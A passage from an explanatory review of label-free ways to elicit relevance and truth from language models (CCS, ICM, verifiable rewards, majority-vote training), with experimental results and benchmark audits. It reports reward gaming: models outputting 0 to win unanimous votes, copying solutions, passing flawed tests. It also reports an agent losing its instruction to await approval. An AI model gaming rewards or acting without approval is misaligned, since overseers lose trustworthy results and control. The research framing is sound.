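3. An algorithm works only inside a frame that people have supplied, directly or through its data and objective. An algorithm for choosing frames would need a frame of its own, and so on without end.
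4. Whether something is relevant depends on goals. Only a being that has to keep itself alive has goals of its own, while a machine's purposes come from outside.
5. Organisms do realise relevance, so they do something that no algorithm can capture completely. For a machine on its own, nothing is relevant.

The first two steps are plausible, and Anna and Ben are a small example of why no list of relevant features would suit every searcher. The regress in the third step is less convincing because it assumes that a program must choose a frame before it starts. A trained network makes no such choice, since training has already set how strongly each part of an input affects the output. An infant doesn't choose its first frame either, because evolution provided it.

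Jaeger and colleagues say that even learning without labels takes place inside an implicit human frame. People do choose the corpus and the objective, but when the corpus covers most of what people write about, the frame is so broad that we can infer little from it about which problems a model will fail to solve.

Current language models handle many problems that nobody has specified in detail, including some that Dennett's robots would have struggled with. Given a one-sentence bug report, a coding agent can search thousands of files, open a few and often find the fault, without first proving that the other files don't matter. At TREC, the assessor rejected a passage of clues about an unnamed Roman commander, but UMBRELA gave it full marks because the clues fitted Marius, the subject of the query.

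The agents also fail in ways that fit the theory. When the OpenClaw agent compressed its context window, it lost the instruction that mattered most to its owner, which was to wait for approval. Compression requires judging what is relevant, and the agent did this badly. *Realize What Matters* (2026) treats such failures as an engineering problem. It derives computational principles for organising large contexts from Vervaeke's account, in which relevance depends on the task and emerges through interaction with the environment.

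None of this refutes Jaeger and colleagues, because they accept that algorithms can mimic relevance realisation and deny only that the imitation is ever complete. But people don't notice everything relevant either, so an incomplete imitation could still match people at most tasks. The argument doesn't establish a level of performance that machines cannot reach.

The fourth step matters most for deciding where human input is needed, but its claim about machines is open to dispute. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the reference frame from which someone describes it. If so, there may be no neutral way to say that a bacterium has goals of its own and a program doesn't. The paper offers no formal proof and leaves open how to choose a frame.

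Even if machines have no goals of their own, they can use a person's goals to judge what is relevant. A search engine can find the form a user needs to complain about a heat pump without caring about the heat pump, but it does need some indication that the user wants to complain. Broad instructions leave out more of the information a system needs. For example, an agent told only to keep an inbox in order still needs information about how serious the owner considers a missed email to be.

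## Eliciting judgements of truth without labels

A noise test is relevant to Ben and not to Anna, but the noise levels it reports are correct or incorrect for both of them. Truth is therefore a more promising judgement to get from data alone than relevance, because a system doesn't need to know who is asking. However, a model may represent the truth and still output something else. A base model continues text, including text that repeats common misconceptions, and training on human ratings can reward answers that look right to the raters but are wrong.

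In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed to avoid both problems by reading the truth from a model's internal state. They assumed that pretraining had already produced a representation of truth, so nobody would have to teach the model one.

This is plausible because tracking truth helps a model predict the next word. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes an artificial world in which every subject has one correct attribute. Each training text states two facts, and in a small share of the texts random errors replace both correct attributes. The errors are paired because real writers also tend to be either reliable or unreliable. A text that says the capital of France is Paris is more likely to get the capital of Italy right than one that says it is Oslo. A model can therefore predict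 the second fact better if it tracks whether the first was true. Even in this simple world, models learn to separate true from false statements much as large language models do. But in real text, truth is mixed up with style, topic and how often people repeat a claim, so a model could also learn many features that only correlate with truth.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues' method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model processes each statement and computes a list of internal numbers called activations. The two lists differ because the last words differ, and perhaps also because one statement is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the last word, CCS averages the activations of all the "Yes" statements and subtracts that average from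 the activations of each one. It does the same for the "No" statements.

It then trains a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the activations as its input:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the adjusted list of activations, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets θ and b. The language model itself stays the same. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" texts are true, training minimises the average over all questions of

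[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence. Two outputs of 0.5 give a total loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.2. The answer is "Yes" if the average is above 0.5.

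Across five models and ten data sets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly (adjusted so that they chose each answer equally often) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. One model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. But starting the prompt with correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop rather than the wrong answers.

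CCS still needs a little label information to determine which of its two groups of answers is true, because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored both possible assignments against the test labels and kept the better one. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the true group without labels, presumably because "A and B" is true only if both parts are.

### Other features that fit

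CCS relies on the assumption that few features other than truth behave consistently under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions can do so. For example, a probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to questions containing the letter q, and the reverse to all others, has a loss of zero because it is perfectly consistent and confident, but it can't be used to tell which answers are true.

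The proof shows only that such a probe exists. A linear probe might be unable to compute the property, or training might never find a probe that does, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They took film reviews that CCS could normally sort into positive and negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. CCS and two standard clustering methods then did no better than chance at separating positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the CCS probes instead sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

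A more realistic distraction had the same effect. When the prompt for each film review included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, Alice gave wrong answers only about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies and gave the right answers about everything else, though the other methods were mostly unaffected by her answers. Farquhar and colleagues caution that a probe in the film review experiment may have detected only whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" matched, not anyone's beliefs.

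A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the models still represented the right answers, but CCS had selected something else. CCS's results also seem to depend little on its consistency term. Burns and colleagues reached 70.1% accuracy just by taking the direction in which the paired activations differed most, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this method and CCS tended to give the same answers.

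More consistency rules might exclude "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt they would exclude Alice. To predict text from the internet, a model has to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few such truth-like features, so people could go through them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect far too many for that, though neither side has counted them.

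*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a fix that divides the activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average. If "Banana" and "Shed" form two clusters, this removes the difference between them. But a later test, which used a professor's opinion instead of Alice's, showed no appreciable improvement.

Labels don't always solve the problem either. If the model follows its instructions in every training example, the labels may fit "what the instructions called for" as well as they fit "true". *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe can fail for this reason even though the truth can still be read from the activations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) built a probe using examples in which the instructions and the truth conflict. In a test where true answers tended to be the less likely and less obedient ones, this probe ranked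 a true answer above a false one 97.6% of the time, while earlier probes did far worse. To choose those examples, someone first had to recognize that a probe might confuse obedience with truth.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues' *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM) searches for a set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Each item is a text that ends with a phrase such as "I think this claim is", and its label is "True" or "False". ICM looks for labels that the base model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them.

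The first part of the score is *mutual predictability*. For each item xᵢ in a data set D, the model sees all the other items with their labels and assigns a probability to the label yᵢ. The score adds up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled items)

It is high if the labels follow a single rule that the model can pick up from examples. Labels that depend on the letter q would score badly unless the model noticed the pattern. But the model can predict labels very easily if they are all "True", so ICM also counts contradictions:

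I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

where c is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise. Two different answers to a sum can't both be correct, for example, and if response A is better than B, then B can't be better than A. The full score is

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

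They illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The first two statements need opposite labels, and so do the last two. The table adds invented probabilities to show how the score works.

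| Labels for 1–4 | Probability of each label given the rest | α·P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.80 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The second row reverses every label in the first. CCS can't choose between such opposite sets of labels, but ICM can, because the model has learned from its corpus how people use "harmless" and "true". The third row scores badly because its labels follow no obvious rule.

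With these numbers the last row has the highest score, even though it contains two contradictions, each of which the double sum counts twice. Wen and colleagues had the same problem in practice. Maximising U(D) alone left many contradictions, so their search also removes them directly.

Trying every combination of labels is impossible, since even 100 items have about 10³⁰ of them. The search builds up the labels gradually:

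1. Give random labels to a few items, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another item, or return to one that already has a label. Unlabelled items that could contradict existing labels get priority.
3. Give it the label that the model considers most probable in view of the others.
4. If this contradicts an existing label, try the consistent combinations for the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
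5. Keep the change if U(D) rises. If it falls by an amount d, keep the change anyway with probability exp(−d/T).

The temperature T starts at 10 and declines as the search goes on. The search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the first step, but only about a 2% chance at the thousandth. It can therefore move away from a poor set of labels early on, while later it accepts few changes that lower the score. Because the search can revise its initial labels, accuracy on one benchmark dropped only moderately even when all of them were wrong.

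### Matching human labels

Wen and colleagues compared ICM with training on *golden labels*, a benchmark's reference answers, which researchers treat as correct. Three of the four tasks used TruthfulQA, which contains answers to questions that tend to attract misconceptions; GSM8K, which contains solutions to school maths problems; and Alpaca, which contains pairs of responses to compare for helpfulness and harmlessness. The fourth task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written.

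| Task | ICM | Golden labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (single human labels) | 53% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | Not reported |

For Alpaca, ICM is compared with training labels that each came from one person, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four people. ICM may have done better there because it avoided some individual quirks and mistakes.

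A model can be better at a task than the people who would label its data. When asked to guess bloggers' gender, five annotators, all native speakers, were right about 60% of the time on 100 test pairs, compared with 80% for ICM. The researchers could score the guesses because the bloggers had reported their own gender. When the researchers used the annotators' labels as examples, the model did not reach its full ability.

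The errors in ICM's labels also did less harm than random errors. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some labels in a correct set until it was only as accurate as ICM's, and the model learned less from that set. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better.

For a more practical test, they labelled 5,000 pairs of responses with the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet and trained a reward model on those labels. Because real requests were too long for hundreds of examples to fit into one prompt, they divided the data into parts, fine-tuned the model on all but one, used it to relabel the remaining part, and repeated this for the others. The reward model was less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 high-quality human labels, but more accurate than one trained on 512.

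Wen and colleagues then used each full-size reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were especially good for maths and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they don't directly measure what users want. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei have since applied ICM to moral judgements in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026).

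### Where the information comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, ask where the supervision in such methods comes from, and answer that it is already in the pretrained model. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers as its joint log probability,

log P(y₁) + log P(y₂ | y₁) + log P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

with the questions left out here for brevity. ICM uses a close relative in which each label depends on all the others. Coherent answers are also easy to compress. A set with probability 1/1,024 takes 10 bits to specify, while one with probability 1/8 takes 3.

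A learner with a few labels and many unlabelled questions can look for answers that fit the labels and take few bits to specify under some prior, a probability distribution over complete sets of answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that the best worst-case guarantee for methods of this kind comes from the prior closest to the process that generates the right answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest available prior. The theorem assumes some labels, and its extension to the case with no labels is partly conjecture. It also gives no reason to expect good results where the model's prior poorly matches the answers people want.

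In an extreme case, Wen and colleagues invented a reader who always prefers the poem that mentions the sun. ICM predicted this reader's choices no better than chance, because the instruction was only to pick the better poem.

No label-free method could have done better in general. A second reader might always prefer the poem without the sun. Both readers would present the same pairs and the same instruction, so any method without labels must treat them alike. Each answer is right for one reader and wrong for the other, so a method that agrees with the first on 70% of the pairs agrees with the second on 30%, and the average is always 50%. A more capable model faces the same limit. A few labelled pairs would remove it, as would changing the instruction to "choose the poem that mentions the sun".

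ICM would also fail for someone who wanted true statements labelled "False". It succeeds on truth because people normally use "True" to mean true, and the model's training data reflects this. Wen and colleagues call a concept *salient* if the model readily applies it to the task as described. Truth was salient enough on their benchmarks, unlike a private liking for the sun.

### Simpler methods and trouble with replication

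Much of ICM's success does not require its elaborate search. In early 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including Fabien Roger, one of the original ICM researchers, analysed the method's components in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. For each simple method, they measured how much it closed the gap between the base model without examples and the same model with many golden labels in its prompt.

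Showing the model a few randomly labelled items closed 53–93% of the gap, depending on the task. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example brought the model within a percentage point of its accuracy with golden examples. On GSM8K, the model reached about 61% with random labels and 68% with golden ones. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so they must help by making the task and its format clearer.

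*Bootstrapping* does better. The model labels some items, these labels become examples in the next round's prompt, and the process repeats. Together with a rule against contradictions, this closed 83–100% of the gap, or 91–99% when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the labels. Bootstrapping may raise mutual predictability without calculating it, because the model chooses each new label based partly on earlier ones.

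Part of the original gap came from a stray space at the end of the prompt. Llama models usually attach a space to the start of the next word, so ending the prompt with a space makes ordinary words less likely to follow. Given "The capital of France is" with an extra space at the end, the model continued with "1300KM from Spain". Removing the space improved accuracy slightly when the prompt contained no examples, and more when it contained random examples.

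Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code, even after checking the settings with Wen and colleagues. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. On authors' gender, it peaked near 65% and fell to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. One of the original researchers had independently repeated the result with separate code and another model, so the method can work, but it seems fragile. Users would need labels to measure the accuracy and stop the search at its peak.

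When the training set grew from about 2,000 items to about 30,000, golden labels raised accuracy by about 10 more percentage points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing or fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size. They think the model learns something new from large sets of labels, whereas small sets mainly show it which of its existing abilities to use. If so, matching golden labels on 2,000 items is a fairly weak test of a method.

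### Politics, professors and questions without answers

Standard benchmarks also make elicitation easy because truth is usually the most obvious way to divide the items. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested bootstrapping, CCS and several other probes, but not ICM itself, which takes a lot of compute to run.

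One test used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the question was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, almost every method's answers still matched leaning better. The only exceptions were probes that combined many directions in the activations. For the other methods, changing the question failed to elicit the right judgement, even though the two questions are clearly different.

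More salient distractions seem to reduce accuracy more. Canavan and colleagues gave models a correct and an incorrect solution to each maths problem and added a remark that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. The remark lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points in most cases, and rewriting it in the past or future tense changed it by less than 2. Probes trained with labels on an easier task were also vulnerable.

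A label-free method could realistically pick out a politician's or professor's opinion instead of the truth, since people are likely to want such methods for questions they can't settle themselves. Opinions on these questions may be widespread in the corpus, consistent with one another, and wrong, so a method that looks for coherent answers could find those opinions instead.

Some questions have no correct answer for a model to find. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Ideally, a method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. They measured this by

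½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores for maths and X is an equal mixture of the scores for both. The value is near 1 if the political scores all lie close to the average for maths, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every label-free method came out below 0.6. Some ranked the maths solutions well but were about as confident on gun rights as on arithmetic. A probe trained with labels did much better, but its training had included an explicit target of 0.5 for political claims. The mixture is artificial, as Canavan and colleagues accept, and some methods simply separated the two sources of text.

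### The human input that remains

Someone has to describe the task, and rewording the description can change the results a lot even when its meaning hardly changes. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS did better on TruthfulQA when the prompt asked for literal answers, but CCS includes no way to choose the prompt. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of an early version of ICM, Wen, Ankner and colleagues write that people still need to supply a description or a constitution (a set of written principles). ICM could label which of two responses follows a principle better, but people would have to check that the model interprets the principle as they intended.

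People also write the consistency rules. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule for Alpaca, ICM almost always gave every item the same label. On TruthfulQA, removing it made results only moderately worse. That is reassuring, because Shrivastava and colleagues discovered that the rule there used the golden labels. It forced all answers to a question with the same golden label to receive the same predicted label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all marked wrong. A model that was sure Rome was wrong would automatically label Saint Petersburg correctly too. The 90.9% on TruthfulQA is therefore not a purely label-free result.

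The choice of examples can supply information too. Burns and colleagues balanced their data so that both answers were equally common, and Shrivastava and colleagues put equal numbers of "True" and "False" labels into their prompts. In real use, people may not know the right proportions. If nearly all the solutions in a collection are correct, "this solution is correct" is nearly always true and "this solution is incorrect" is nearly always false. CCS subtracts the average for each statement to remove the difference in wording, but here that should also remove much of the difference between true and false.

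Canavan and colleagues found that CCS did get significantly worse when every maths solution in the training set was correct. But when every solution was incorrect, it did at least as well as on balanced data, although the same argument predicts that it should fail there too. The effect of imbalance is evidently hard to predict without testing.

Researchers need labels to test label-free methods. They have also used labels to decide which side of a CCS probe means "true" and to choose which layer of the model to take activations from. Wen and colleagues gave CCS both advantages when they compared it with ICM, and ICM still performed better. Such labels would not exist for a task beyond human ability. Canavan and colleagues warn that a label-free method meant to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would miss could fail without its users noticing, possibly until after a catastrophe.

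## Correctness that games, proofs and tests can check

Some tasks have a built-in way to check the result. A finished game has a winner, a program passes or fails its tests, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. A system can learn from millions of these results without anyone judging the individual cases.

### Learning Go from the rules

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and whoever controls more of it at the end wins. It is hard to judge who is ahead in the middle of a game. Earlier versions of DeepMind's program AlphaGo first trained on thousands of human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played only against itself (DeepMind, 2017).

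Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability pₐ for each move a, along with a value v that predicts the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, guided by the network. The moves it explores most often get the highest probabilities πₐ, which are usually a better guide than pₐ.
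2. It chooses a move using πₐ and continues until the game ends.
3. The rules determine the winner. Each position in the game gets the label z = 1 if the player to move went on to win and z = −1 otherwise.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ, plus a small penalty on large parameters.

The first term moves the evaluation towards the actual result. If the network evaluated a position at 0.2 and the player won, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. A single game is weak evidence, because a player can win from a bad position if the opponent blunders, but such wins average out over many games. The second term trains the network to choose the moves the search favoured, which makes the next round of searches stronger.

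After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had the same algorithm and network design but also used human games and hand-designed features.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves in human games. It predicted professionals' moves and the winners of their games better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it after less than 24 hours of training.

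The two networks had learned different judgements. The rules alone determine whether a move leads to a win against good play, so self-play can provide evidence about it. A professional's choice of move also depends on how people learn and teach the game. For example, beginners learn early about "ladders", a simple way of capturing stones that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. It also rediscovered several standard corner sequences and eventually played previously unknown variants more often.

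Besides the rules, people supplied the grid and the fact that rotating the board doesn't change the game. They also had to make the goal more precise, because human scoring gives no definite result if play stops before the borders between territories are settled. The researchers therefore trained the program with a formal scoring rule that always gives a definite result.

### Verifiable rewards for maths and code

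*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* applies the same idea to language models. The model writes several solutions to a maths problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. For code, the checking program runs a set of tests instead. Training then makes a solution more or less likely according to its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average for that problem. If 2 of 8 solutions are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. If all 8 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

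Automatic checking works best when checking a solution is easier than finding one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) gives the example of integrals. Finding a formula for an integral can be very hard, but a computer can check a proposed formula by calculating its value at a few points. Similarly, a mathematician may need years to find a proof that the proof checker Lean can verify in seconds. Unlike comparing final answers, these checks don't require someone to have solved every problem first.

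Verifiable rewards are now a standard part of training reasoning models, and performance on tasks that software can check has risen quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public tasks from real software projects, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Verifiable rewards were only one of many changes to the models over that period, and the benchmark's tests turned out to have serious flaws.

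### Voting instead of verifying

Several groups have tried reinforcement learning without reference answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question 64 times and the most common answer becomes the label. Solutions that match the label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The method trains directly on the test questions, but without their reference answers.

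| Model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 (maths problems) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2024 | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 48.6% | 63.7% |

He and colleagues work out what voting does to the answers on a single question. Suppose the majority answer has probability p, and a penalty of strength β discourages the model from changing. If training ran to its optimum with that answer as the label, the probability would become

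p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

which multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). If this factor is 3, a probability of 40% rises to 67%, then 86%, then 95%. Real updates go only part of the way each time. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is correct, so training strengthens a wrong majority just as much as a right one.

Other methods reward the model's confidence, which He and colleagues show has a similar effect. They trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22, it became more certain of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one.

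Training on one problem could correct the model's answers to other problems even when most of the rewarded answers were wrong. The model may already give the right answer to those other problems more often than any other answer, though not reliably, and training generally makes it give its most common answers more often.

A majority vote can be wrong because the model's most common answer is wrong, or because a small sample happened to favour another answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two errors. Taking more samples reduces the second, but the first generally cannot be identified without outside supervision, so the paper's method only tries to limit the damage from the second. The method matched or beat the strongest existing voting method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

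### Collapse

Training on majority votes often works for a while and then fails badly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on three sets of maths problems, using either majority votes or the true answers. On two of the sets, voting matched the best accuracy reached with true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, voting kept pace at first, but its accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps, at 75% of the final performance with true answers, and then collapsed.

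The model's reward jumped as its accuracy fell, because it had begun to end its solutions with nearly the same answer whatever the question, which guarantees a unanimous vote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a case of this in a model trained on science questions. Asked to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 when asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, after deriving the right formula. Every sample agreed on 0, so both solutions received full reward.

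Rewarding confidence also causes problems. One method rewards the product of the probabilities of all the words in a solution. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a ten-word solution scores 0.35 and a hundred-word one scores about 0.00003, so the model learns to write short solutions. Methods that reward low average uncertainty per word led to repetitive text instead. He et al. tuned the settings of five label-free rewards and found that nearly all of them eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

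In their experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse over 600 steps, while training on 512 or more consistently did. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) suggests this is because updates from different problems can push the model in a shared direction and so reinforce each other. Removing that direction prevented collapse, and restoring it made the model collapse again.

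Shafayat and colleagues point out that a developer can stop training at the peak, but finding the peak takes a small labelled set, as with ICM. They also suggest using the time to collapse to predict which models will benefit from training with true answers. They call this measure label-free, yet they define collapse by how often the model's rewards match those from the true answers.

### Random rewards

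A label-free method can also raise scores without giving the model information about which answers are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes an experiment in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with true rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and the gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

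It is puzzling that random rewards have any effect, because they should favour and discourage any given solution equally often. One explanation is clipping, a standard limit on how much an update can change the probability of an output. Clipping may stop the random updates from cancelling out, which would strengthen a habit the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of code. Another explanation is that the model saw the benchmark during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with only 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards make Qwen models retrieve memorised answers.

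*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the prompt's format also matters, since leaving out the usual instruction to put the answer in a box can substantially change the starting score of Qwen's maths models. But memorisation and format may not fully explain the gains from random rewards, which some researchers also report in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared checkpoints saved during training. Early checkpoints barely improved under any reward, and later ones improved under true rewards. At still later checkpoints, some runs also reached high accuracy with random rewards. This suggests that random rewards can bring out an ability only once the model has developed it.

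These results make the gains from voting harder to interpret, especially for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. The Llama 3.1 8B result is better evidence that votes carry some information, because voting raised the model's score by 15 points on a benchmark where random rewards did little for Llama models. But the comparison is rough, because the experiments used different prompts and settings. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is unsettled when label-free training works.

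### Problems a model sets itself

Another approach keeps the verifier but has the model write its own problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that invents short programs and questions about them. The model must then predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to check each answer.

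The model also earns a reward for the problems it writes. If the model solves a problem in a fraction r of its attempts, the reward for writing that problem is 1 − r, unless every attempt fails, in which case the reward is 0. A problem that the model solves in 2 of 8 attempts therefore earns 0.75, and one that it always or never solves earns nothing.

Two models with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 10.9 and 15.2 points on maths benchmarks, despite training only on these programming problems. The paper describes this as learning with "zero data", but both models had already been pretrained on large amounts of human-made text. The researchers also chose Python, the kinds of question and the formula for a useful problem. Running code can check whether an answer is correct, but not whether it meets other standards. A Llama model trained in this way occasionally produced reasoning that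 Zhao and colleagues found concerning, and they call for safety-aware training.

### What the checker doesn't check

Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what a mathematician meant. For instance, Goldbach's conjecture claims that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone leaves out "greater than 2", the formal version is false because 2 is not the sum of two primes, and Lean accepts the disproof. Lean would also accept proofs of countless true statements about particular sums that nobody has any reason to prove. People decide which theorems are worth proving, or write the instructions a program uses to select them.

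Software tests leave even more to human judgement. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems taken from bug reports and other requests in public Python projects. A model is given the request and the code, writes a change, and succeeds if the change passes hidden tests. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, which is about 16% of the whole benchmark even if all the other problems are sound.

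In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a tool read Python's type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so many valid solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

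Some models passed such tests anyway because their training data included the project's later code or release notes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included the possibility that a later version of the software had added a parameter that the tests required but the request did not.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. An automated review flagged 27.4% of the benchmark's tasks as broken, and engineers flagged 34.1%. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Some tests also accepted incomplete work. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, while the automated review found it in 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds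 that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The original programmers wrote many of these tests, often after long discussions with colleagues, to check their own change rather than to define every acceptable solution. If developers used the tests as training rewards, models would learn to guess function names or to stop once the tests passed.

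### Rewards from experience

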